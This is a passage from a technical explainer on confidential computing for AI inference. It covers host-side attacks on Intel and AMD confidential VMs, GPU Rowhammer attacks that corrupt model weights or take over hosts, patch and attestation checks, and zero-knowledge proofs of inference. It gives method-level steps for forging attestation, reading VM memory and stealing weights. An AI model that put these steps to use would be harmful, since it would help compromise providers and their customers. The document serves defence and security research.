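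Software can reduce one of the two weaknesses in the meantime. Intel advises developers to mix random values into sensitive data so that equal values look different. Reusing the same random value only makes the attacker's dictionary larger, so the program has to choose a new one for every write, which takes extra storage. This makes recording attacks such as TEE.fail harder but does not protect against DDRop, because the attacker can drop data without recognising it.

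Intel's published plans don't include a return to the old design. In October 2026 Intel announced that its forthcoming Diamond Rapids processors will be the last Xeons with SGX, and that it will concentrate on TDX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. It gave customers' preference for protecting whole virtual machines as its reason and did not cite security. Intel plans to add trusted connections to devices such as GPUs, post-quantum cryptography and better attestation to TDX, but it has given no dates and does not list freshness among the additions.

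Ending SGX will also affect TDX, because Intel currently uses SGX enclaves to sign TDX's attestation reports. Later processors will presumably need another way to sign them. Keeping the signing keys off the memory bus would prevent the key theft in TEE.fail, but not DDRop's forged measurement, because Intel's firmware signs that measurement itself and the attacker doesn't need to steal a key.

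## Software attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines

AMD promises that SEV-SNP protects a CVM from malicious software on the host, including the hypervisor and the start-up firmware (also called BIOS or UEFI). In 2026, researchers published at least six attacks that break this promise. Unlike TEE.fail and DDRop, these attacks don't require opening the server, which AMD never promised to protect against.

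A confidential GPU offers little protection once the host can read the CVM attached to it, because prompts and weights pass through the CVM in plaintext. Meta's Private Processing, for example, relies on SEV-SNP for the CVMs that handle WhatsApp messages.

### How SEV-SNP keeps the host out

SEV-SNP's root of trust is the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small processor inside the AMD chip that runs only firmware signed by AMD. It sets the encryption keys, signs attestation reports, and performs sensitive tasks that the host may request but not carry out itself, such as moving a CVM's memory.

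The Reverse Map Table (RMP) records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory. The hardware checks it whenever software or a device tries to use a page, so the hypervisor can't overwrite a CVM's data with an old copy. The RMP is stored in ordinary memory, and some of its own entries protect it. *RMPocalypse*, an attack from October 2025, showed that this leaves a gap in protection at start-up, because the table can't protect itself until the PSP has filled it in.

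All memory traffic travels over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. Its routing rules determine whether an address leads to memory or to a device such as a graphics card. The PSP sets and locks the rules for memory. The host's firmware sets the rules for devices, which vary from one motherboard to another.

The PSP also keeps a guest context page for each CVM. The page holds the CVM's launch measurement and its policy, which includes whether the host may debug the CVM. The PSP encrypts the page, but only the RMP stops the host from overwriting it.

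### Fabricked: a setup that never happened

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, used the device rules to interfere with the PSP:

1. Leave the rules unlocked. The host's altered firmware skips the step that locks the device rules.
2. Redirect the traffic. Before SEV-SNP starts, the hypervisor adds a device rule that covers the RMP's addresses. The fabric applies device rules to the PSP's requests first, even when the PSP is addressing memory.
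3. Lose the writes. The PSP writes the RMP's initial entries, but they go to an address where no device responds, and the fabric discards them. The PSP receives no error and completes the setup.
4. Restore the rules. The RMP still contains whatever the host put there beforehand, including entries that let the host edit the table.

The host can now overwrite a guest context page. To read the hospital's records, it changes the encrypted block that contains the debug setting. As in DDRop's attack on Intel, each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on. In 1,006 trials, Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 attempts on average and 1.59 milliseconds. Once debugging is on, the PSP decrypts the CVM's memory at the host's request. The hospital checked the policy before the change, so it sees nothing wrong.

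The host forges attestation by starting an approved program, copying its measurement, and putting the copy in the context page of a CVM that runs a malicious program. The PSP then signs a report containing the false measurement. The attack worked every time. As with DDRop, a list of approved processors would not expose the forgery.

The researchers tested only one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10. It based this score on a serious loss of integrity and no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers read a CVM's memory.

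Some motherboards reject firmware that their maker hasn't signed, which would hinder an intruder who controlled only the hypervisor. SEV-SNP doesn't check for this protection, and cloud providers often use their own motherboards, so the provider is the most plausible attacker.

### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

Three later attacks also exploit the PSP's reliance on settings that the host controls.

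**BreakFAST** works without altered firmware. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor could make the control registers of an internal component overlap with the memory addresses of a CVM it had created. When the hypervisor had the PSP perform a routine operation on that memory, the PSP wrote to the registers instead. The hypervisor isn't allowed to write to them itself, but the PSP has the highest privileges on the chip. They used this to switch off the check that keeps devices out of CVM memory, then forged attestation and enabled debugging on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, in 1 to 25 milliseconds.

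**Staleus** exploits out-of-date memory rather than redirection. Processors keep recent data in caches, so the copy in main memory may be old. The hypervisor can change a setting that makes the PSP ignore the caches. According to *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the PSP then reads old data, and a later transfer from the cache can overwrite the PSP's changes. The attack gave the host full access to a CVM's memory on Zen 4 and Zen 5 and succeeded every time.

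**Mior**, like Fabricked, attacks the setup of the RMP. *Mior* (2026) explains that the host sends both the PSP's writes and its reads to a device, so the start-up checks pass, whereas in Fabricked the writes disappear. The researchers used a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads back the values it writes, and the card could return them. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable but did not test them.

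Mior requires control of the firmware, the hypervisor and a plug-in device. AI servers usually contain several such devices, so needing one is hardly an obstacle.

### StackWarp: shifting a program's place in memory

StackWarp, which researchers at Germany's CISPA institute published in January 2026, attacks the main processor cores instead of the PSP. Programs keep temporary values and return addresses (where to continue after finishing a subtask) in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. AMD's cores have a circuit that speeds up changes to this pointer, and an undocumented control bit lets the hypervisor interfere with that circuit.

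A StackWarp attacker must control the host and run code on the same core as the confidential virtual machine (CVM), which is possible with hyperthreading because it lets one core run two programs at once. The attacker can then shift the CVM's stack pointer to make a program use the wrong data or continue from the wrong place in its code. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the researchers bypassed password checks and ran their own code in the CVM's operating system.

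They also recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature. An RSA key depends on a public number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, programs usually compute a signature modulo p and modulo q separately, then combine the two halves. If an error affects only the half modulo q, the faulty signature s′ is still correct modulo p. With public exponent e and signed value m, p then divides s′ᵉ − m but q does not, so

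p = gcd(s′ᵉ − m, n)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Take n = 33, e = 3 and m = 2. The correct signature is 29, but an error in the half modulo 11 might produce 8. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the largest number that divides both 510 and 33 is 3, one of the secret primes.

The researchers list Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* excludes the first two generations of EPYC server processors, which don't support SEV-SNP. AMD rates the flaw at 4.6 and again scores it as causing no loss of confidentiality, despite the stolen key.

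### Skyfall: data left in the cache

Skyfall, published in November 2026, requires only control of the hypervisor. The hypervisor tries to run a CVM and deliberately triggers a failure. By then, the processor has already loaded part of the CVM's saved state into its cache, and it skips the usual clean-up.

The hypervisor can't read this data directly. To find data quickly, the cache predicts its location from a short hash of its address. According to *SKYFALL*, an attacker can choose an address of their own with the same hash as the secret's address, so the processor briefly uses the secret before it detects the mistake. The attacker then infers the secret from small differences in timing.

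The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test CVM that they modified to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could instead run the CVM one step at a time until the key appeared. Unlike the other five attacks, Skyfall only reads data.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and firmware | The PSP's writes to the RMP disappear |
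| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | The PSP writes to control registers instead of memory |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | The PSP works with outdated data |
| Mior | Hypervisor, firmware and a plug-in device | The PSP sets up a table on the device instead of in memory |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor and a program on the CVM's core | The CVM's stack pointer moves |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | The CVM's data stays in the cache |

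### Patches

The hospital can't install any of these fixes. AMD sends most of them to server makers, who build them into firmware updates that the cloud provider has to install.

- **Fabricked:** AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and published the flaw in April 2026.
- **BreakFAST:** AMD (2026) lists the same firmware packages as for Fabricked. It rates the two underlying flaws at 8.5 and 5.9.
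- **Staleus:** AMD accepted that the attack was within its threat model and issued an advisory, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*.
- **StackWarp:** AMD released new microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor cores) in July 2025. The full firmware packages came out between June and December 2025, depending on the processor.
- **Mior:** AMD lists new PSP firmware dated 12 August 2026, but planned to send server makers the full package only in December.
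- **Skyfall:** AMD lists new microcode with the same August date and planned the full package for November.

The usual practice of telling vendors about a flaw before the public is awkward for confidential virtual machines. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers, who may be the attackers, have to learn about a flaw before their customers do. The researchers told only AMD and left the company to coordinate the patches.

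### Checking for a patch in the attestation report

An SEV-SNP report gives separate version numbers for the PSP's SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. The hospital can set a minimum for each and refuse to send records to a machine that falls short. AMD published these minimums, in hexadecimal:

| Processor series | Firmware number for Fabricked | Microcode number for StackWarp |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Zen 3) | 1D, plus a mitigation bit | DE or 47, depending on the model |
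| EPYC 8004 (Zen 4) | 1C | None given |
| EPYC 9004 (Zen 4) | 1C | 56, 51 or 1B, depending on the model |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 5 | 51 or 4E, depending on the model |

The microcode number is the last two digits of the full version. The Fabricked test machine ran version 0x0B002116, so its report would show 16. The minimum for that processor is 51, so a hospital that required the StackWarp patch would reject the machine. The numbers can't be compared across processor models, so the hospital also has to check which model the machine uses.

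The hospital can also guard against StackWarp by checking the report to confirm that the CVM's policy forbids hyperthreading. Ruiyi Zhang, who helped discover the attack, recommends temporarily disabling hyperthreading for CVMs whose integrity is especially important.

The BreakFAST fix is harder to check for, because AMD removed the minimum version numbers from its bulletin on 24 September 2026 without explaining why. The same packages fixed Fabricked, so a machine that meets the Fabricked minimum probably has the BreakFAST fix too. This isn't certain, because the version numbers cover only parts of a package.

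According to AMD, the more serious BreakFAST flaw might also let an attacker run code on the PSP, which could then report a false version. The hospital should therefore also check the version in AMD's certificate for the processor, as WhatsApp now does.

A provider can also run a CVM on a machine that passes the check and then move it to one that would fail. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) proposes small design changes that would let outsiders detect a move to a vulnerable machine.

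### When a fixed flaw is followed by a related one

Fabricked worked because the PSP didn't check that the device rules were locked, and the fabric applied those rules to the PSP's memory requests. AMD's bulletin describes only the missing check. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't tell whether fixing the routing would require a new processor. BreakFAST relies on the same routing behaviour, which suggests that checking one setting doesn't remove the underlying weakness.

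*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the same research group, traces the problem to the fabric's original purpose. AMD designed it for servers whose owners trusted their own firmware and hypervisor, but confidential computing later treated both as potential attackers. The fabric's settings are spread across dozens of components, so there are too many combinations to test them all.

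But a series of related attacks doesn't prove that the patches failed. Mior's discoverers say it is unrelated to the Fabricked fix and also works on earlier firmware. Much of this work comes from one group at ETH Zurich, which could reuse what it had learned about the fabric, so the series partly reflects where researchers were looking. Skyfall is a clearer case of an incomplete fix because it exploits gaps in AMD's patches for a group of timing flaws disclosed in July 2025.

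For the hospital, a version check rules out only the attacks known on the day it is made. The first patch for Fabricked came nearly four months after researchers reported the attack to AMD, and during that time no version number could have identified a safe machine. The model company faces a longer-lasting risk, because a later patch can't recover weights that someone has already copied. Both should raise the minimum versions they accept as fixes arrive and repeat attestation on machines that run for months.

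Attesting the host's firmware and operating system, as Apple does, could also help protect AMD servers, because all six attacks require control of the hypervisor.

### Flaws and reviews of Intel TDX

Intel's TDX has also had software flaws. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a malicious hypervisor could disrupt programs in CVMs by sending them false interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and run another routine. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reports that these attacks targeted both TDX and SEV-SNP. In November 2026, Intel and AMD together disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities, some without a fix. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

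Intel also distrusts the host's firmware but uses signed modules and checks inside the main processor to verify the machine's configuration. Staleus doesn't apply to Intel's TDX, which has no equivalent of the PSP as its root of trust. According to the project's page, *BreakFAST* (2026), it is an open question whether a similar attack could work on Intel.

In a security review of TDX that Intel took part in, Google's Project Zero examined the threat of malicious firmware and found no weakness of this kind. The reviewers complained that missing specifications and source code made TDX hard to assess. In a review of SEV-SNP, Google was the first to propose the debug attack that Fabricked later carried out.

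Schlüter and colleagues had planned to study Intel's checks too, but gave up because Intel keeps them secret. They focused on AMD, which has published much of its firmware's source code. The number of published attacks on each company's processors therefore depends partly on how much researchers can inspect, so it is a poor guide to whose processors are safer.

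## Flipping bits in GPU memory: from GPUHammer to GPUThor

A server can check a model's signature when it loads the weights, but that check won't detect later changes. Rowhammer can change the weights without writing to them. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the same GPU, whereas the attacks in the last two sections require control of the host.

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Repeatedly reading one row makes the cells in nearby rows leak charge. If this happens often enough before the chip next refreshes those cells, their bits can flip. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) demonstrated the effect on Intel and AMD computers.

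### What one bit can do to a weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number (FP16), which has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Leaving out the sign, its value is normally

2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

where E is the exponent and F the fraction, both read as whole numbers. For a weight of 0.5, E is 14 and F is 0. The damage depends on which bit flips:

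| Flipped bit | E | F | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 (binary 01110) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 14 | 1 | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 14 | 512 | 0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit | 30 (binary 11110) | 0 | 32,768 |

Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position. A weight this large, multiplied by its input, can outweigh everything else the layer computes.

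### GPUHammer: ruined image classifiers

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, which cloud providers also rent out, and left its error correction off.

The card refreshes its memory about every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cell the researchers found flipped after about 12,300 accesses to a nearby row within that time. The memory also has a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of a memory chip), so the researchers overwhelmed it by hammering more rows than that. They searched four banks for 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip.

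GPUHammer's method of damaging someone else's model assumes that two customers take turns on the same GPU and use a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. The attacker finds a weak cell in their own memory and frees the block containing it, and the victim's program then loads its model there.

They tested five image classifiers with FP16 weights on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. One flip in a top exponent bit had these effects:

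| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so random guessing scores about 0.1%. The table gives the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to eliminate more than 99% of the accuracy on average. Two of the four flips tested caused such losses. The other two landed in fraction bits and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the flips hit their top exponent bit.

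A hospital would soon notice a model that is almost always wrong. The next attacks were harder to notice and did more than damage a model.

### From a damaged model to control of the host

In May 2026, three teams presented Rowhammer attacks on the GPU's page tables, the same kind of address map that DDRop corrupts on Intel servers. NVIDIA's driver keeps these tables in the GPU's own memory. The attacker gets the driver to place one of their page tables on a weak memory cell, then flips a bit so that an entry points to another page table. The attacker's program can then edit its own page tables, which lets it read and write everything in the GPU's memory, including other customers' data.

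Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used this access on an A6000 in several ways:

- They stole a secret key from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges.
- They copied a language model's weights from a running server.
- They disabled one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. This cut the accuracy of the same five image classifiers to about 0.1% and changed their running time by less than 7%. Hashing the weights would not reveal the attack, because the weights are intact.
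- They took full administrative control of the host computer.

The last result matters even when nobody shares the GPU, since a customer's program can use it to take over the provider's machine. The other two teams also reached the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU off. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

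| Attack | Cards | Access to the host |
|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Full control, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 25 cards tested, with flips on nearly all the A6000s | All memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | All memory, with the IOMMU off |

GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU because the GPU still has to exchange messages with its driver on the host. The driver did not check the stated length of those messages, so a false length made it overwrite its own data. The researchers assumed the attacker could learn certain memory addresses on the host by other means.

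*GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* also showed that the problem affects more than one card. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, hammered the rows on both sides of the target and got an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two in GPUHammer. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, attacked the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that GeForge caused 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000.

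All three attacks assumed that error correction was off. This is realistic, since GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards that way by default.

### How error-correcting memory works

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. Imagine a simple version that stores every bit as four copies, so that only 0000 and 1111 are valid. If the memory originally held 0000, it would respond to flips as follows:

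| Flips | Memory now holds | Closest valid pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1000 | 0000 | Corrected |
| Two | 1100 | Both equally close | Detected, but the original is lost |
| Three | 1110 | 1111 | Wrongly "corrected" by flipping the fourth bit |

Real codes need far fewer extra bits but can fail in the same way. On NVIDIA's workstation cards, the check bits take up about 6% of the memory.

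ECC works well against random faults, which rarely hit the same few bytes twice, but an attacker can keep hammering the same row until two flips land in the same few bytes. NVIDIA still had good reason to recommend ECC in 2025, because the attacks known then produced so few flips that ECC could correct them.

### GPUThor: enough flips to defeat ECC

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that obstacle by producing thousands of times as many flips. Earlier attacks had divided their effort evenly between the rows that mattered and decoys meant to divert the memory's built-in defence. The Toronto researchers found that the defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, and that the GPU merges some repeated requests, which makes the hammering less intense. By working around both the defence and the merging, they accessed the important rows up to 6.6 times as often as before.

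They tested four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation with ECC off. In GPUHammer, the A6000 had produced 16 flips per gigabyte. The last two columns give the time needed to find a usable flip and corrupt the page tables:

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes | Time with GPUHammer's method | Time with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
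| A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

The researchers infer that NVIDIA's ECC protects data in groups of 16 bytes, so the double and triple flips are the ones it could not correct.

The researchers turned ECC on for only one of the four cards, the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three didn't offer the option. For those three, the table suggests that ECC would fail but doesn't demonstrate it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reports that the attack succeeded on all four cards with ECC on.

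On the A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it wrongly "corrected". The consequences were:

- **Crashes.** The card suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering, and each one stopped every program on the GPU. If a cloud provider needs about 20 minutes to restart a server, the machine would be down for almost 23% of the time.
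- **A card marked as defective.** The GPU replaces a damaged row with a spare but has only eight spares per bank. The ninth error, within 18 hours, made the card eligible for replacement. A dishonest owner could use this to get a new card under warranty.
- **Control of the host through the triple flip.** ECC reported a successful correction, so the attacker's program kept running. The researchers then took over the host as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on.
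- **Control of the host through double flips.** After detecting an error, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, which could use the corrupted page table in the meantime. Taking over the host needed less than one millisecond, but this method works only with the IOMMU off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable.

The attacker needs about four days to find suitable flips without crashing the card, then less than two minutes to carry out the attack. ECC therefore makes the attack much slower but doesn't prevent it. The evidence for the more powerful method is limited to a single triple flip on one card.

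### NVIDIA's response

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August. According to TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA*, the notice recommends combining ECC with isolation. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* found no patch or CVE as of 7 September.

A software update could make flips harder to exploit, though it can't strengthen the memory cells. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver keep page tables away from users' data and check every value it receives from the GPU.

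### What nobody has shown on data-centre GPUs

Most GPUs that run the largest models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked chips inside the GPU's package. None of the five attacks has produced a bit flip in HBM. GPUHammer tested four banks of an A100, and GPUThor tested one gigabyte of an A30. Both are Ampere cards, so these tests don't cover the H100, the H200 or the Blackwell GPUs that offer confidential computing. GPUThor also failed on several newer cards without HBM, including the L4 and L40.

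Researchers do not know why HBM has resisted so far. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' *GPU Memory Exploits* page suggests that error correction inside the memory chips of the A100 and H100 probably hides single flips. The GPUHammer paper adds that HBM may have a different built-in defence, or may need more hammering before a bit flips.

Rowhammer can, in principle, flip bits in HBM too. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2, an older version, flipped after about 20,000 accesses. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's 2025 notice lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations among those that Rowhammer may affect.

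The GPUThor paper argues that triple flips would also get past the A100's error correction. This is plausible, but it assumes that triple flips can be produced on an A100, where nobody has yet reported even one flip. TecnoAndroid overstates the evidence when it describes the attack as feasible on that card.

Confidential computing should prevent attacks between customers because it gives each customer one or more whole GPUs, so an attacker has no memory rows next to the victim's. This exclusive use matters more here than the firewall around the GPU's memory, which can block reads and writes but can't stop charge from leaking between cells. The GPUBreach team lists its attack's effect under confidential computing as unknown.

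### Protecting weights after loading

The GPUHammer team found that turning on error correction (ECC) on an A6000 slowed machine-learning tests by 3 to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. This is a reasonable tradeoff, since ECC lengthens an attack from about a minute to several days. The provider can also monitor the number of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may reveal hammering. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and that a triple flip that ECC wrongly "corrects" doesn't cause the row to be replaced.

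Giving each customer a whole GPU protects the hospital's model from other customers, but it doesn't protect the provider's host from a customer's own program. The provider should also turn on the IOMMU, which stops GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor's double-flip method from taking over the host.

**Repeated hashing.** Weights don't change during inference, so the server can rehash them at intervals and treat any difference as damage. The GPUBreach paper says these checks easily detect altered weights. The server should compute the reference hash right after loading the weights, because serving software may arrange them differently in memory than in the signed files.

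Each check has to compute the hash and read every weight once, which is roughly as much reading as the GPU does to generate one token with a model that uses all its weights each time. If the server checks every ten minutes, the hospital could receive up to ten minutes of bad suggestions before anyone notices. An attacker with GPUBreach's access could also alter the hashing program if it runs on the GPU, so running the check elsewhere is safer.

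**Checksums.** A server could instead add up the weights in each block and compare the sum with one computed earlier for the same block. This takes less computation than a cryptographic hash and would easily catch a jump from 0.5 to 32,768. An attacker who controlled several flips might choose changes that cancel out in the sum, but a cryptographic hash would still detect them.

**Models that tolerate flips.** The GPUHammer paper also calls for models that can withstand flipped bits. One approach is to limit each weight to the range seen in training, which would turn 32,768 back into a modest number. Another is to store weights as 8-bit integers, so that flipping the top bit shifts a weight by about half its possible range instead of multiplying it by 65,536. An attacker who can choose many bits to flip could still do harm, and neither approach protects the page tables or the program's code.

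Future GPU hardware could count how often a program accesses each memory row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. It could also attach an authentication tag to each page-table entry, which GPUBreach says would fully stop its attack.

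## Proving which model produced an output: DeepProve and its rivals

Hashing the weights in memory helps an honest provider notice if an attacker changes them, but it doesn't protect the hospital from a dishonest provider, which could run a smaller model, or a lower-precision copy of the right one, and charge for the original. The hospital sees only the text that comes back, and it can't hash the weights itself because they are secret. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this problem, but physical and software attacks have forged attestation reports on both Intel and AMD servers.

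A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics instead. The provider attaches a proof to its answer, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. Checking is fast, but producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, and most research in this area is aimed at reducing that computation.

### What the provider commits to

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. The root of a hash tree, like the one in Sigstore's log, can serve as the commitment if the provider mixes in random values so that nobody can use it to test guesses about the weights. Each later proof supports the claim that the committed model produces a particular output from a particular prompt.

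A proof system for such statements needs three properties:

- Completeness: an honest provider's proof passes the check.
- Soundness: a provider that ran a different computation has almost no chance of passing.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer itself reveals.

Zero knowledge keeps the model's weights hidden from the hospital, but the provider can still see the patient record because its server has to read it to run the model.

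The provider could also commit to the cheap model from the start, and every proof would pass. The hospital needs evidence that the commitment is to the model it wants. For example, an evaluator could test the model, receive proofs with its answers, and publish the commitment used in those proofs.

### Sumcheck on a small example

Many of these systems are built on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a long sum has a certain value without the verifier adding up all the terms. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts.

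Let g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y. When x and y are each 0 or 1, g takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the prover claims that they add up to 9.

1. The prover adds up the two values of y but leaves x as a variable X. This gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 1, which the prover sends.
2. The verifier inserts 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 5, and computes 7 × 5 + 1 = 36, which is 2 modulo 17. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) equals 2.
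3. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 10 + 16Y.
4. The verifier inserts 0 and 1 again and gets 10 + 26 = 36, which is 2. It picks another random number, say 3, and computes 10 + 48 = 58, which is 7.
5. The verifier calculates g(5, 3) itself. The result is 10 + 45 + 3 = 58, again 7, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a sum of 10. The honest 7X + 1 would fail at step 2, so the prover might send 8X + 1, which gives 1 + 9 = 10. At the random point 5 this equals 41, or 7 modulo 17, but the true value is 2, so the prover now has a new false claim to defend. It could send 4 + 16Y, which adds up to 7 modulo 17 as required, but at the point 3 this gives 1, while the verifier's own calculation gives 7.

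Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a cheat goes undetected in each round with a probability of at most 1 in 17. Real systems choose from far more numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that draws these random values from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities and puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 2⁻¹⁰³.

Each round removes one variable, so a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, or about 30 for a billion terms. This reduces the verifier's work, but the prover still has to go through all the terms.

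With a real model, the verifier couldn't do step 5 alone because g contains the secret weights. Instead, the provider opens the commitment at the random point and proves that the opened value matches the commitment. The provider derives the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can't choose them freely, and packs the whole exchange into one file. The hospital therefore doesn't have to stay online to pick the numbers.

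### From a matrix product to a sum

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices. Take a layer with two inputs, 1 and 2, and these weights:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for input 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight for input 2 | 2 | 4 |

The outputs are 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. To check both at once, the verifier picks a random r and combines them as (1 − r) × first + r × second. With r = 3, this is −2 × 7 + 3 × 9 = 13.

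Combining the rows of weights in the same way gives −2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = −3 and −2 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 8. Multiplying these by the inputs gives 1 × (−3) + 2 × 8 = 13, which matches the first calculation. If the provider had changed the second output from 9 to 10, the first calculation would have given 16.

The claim about a whole set of outputs is now a claim about one sum of products, which sumcheck can verify. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this takes 12 rounds. The provider then has to justify one combined value of the inputs and one of the weights. The commitment covers the weights. The inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the same procedure applies to that layer, and so on back to the prompt.

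*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a related random combination to prove the multiplication of an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix. This reduces the number of conditions to check from about a × n × b to about a × n + n × b. If all three dimensions are 1,000, the number falls from about a billion to about two million.

### Lookup tables and whole numbers

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but models also use other functions. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Writing an exponential as additions and multiplications would require a great deal of computation.

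Provers use tables instead. With values stored in hundredths, a table of exponentials would pair −50 with 61, because e^−0.5 is about 0.61. The prover then proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the computation needed for this proof grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

Some functions are easier to check than to compute, such as the square root that a model divides by to normalise values. In Wang's method, the prover supplies a whole number r as the root of q and proves that r² ≤ q < (r + 1)². For q = 150, only r = 12 works, since 144 ≤ 150 < 169.

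These proofs require whole-number arithmetic. GPUs normally use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of requests in a batch, and Solberg points out that a single changed token changes every later one. The provider therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and has to serve that version, or the proof will cover a different computation from the one that produced the answer.

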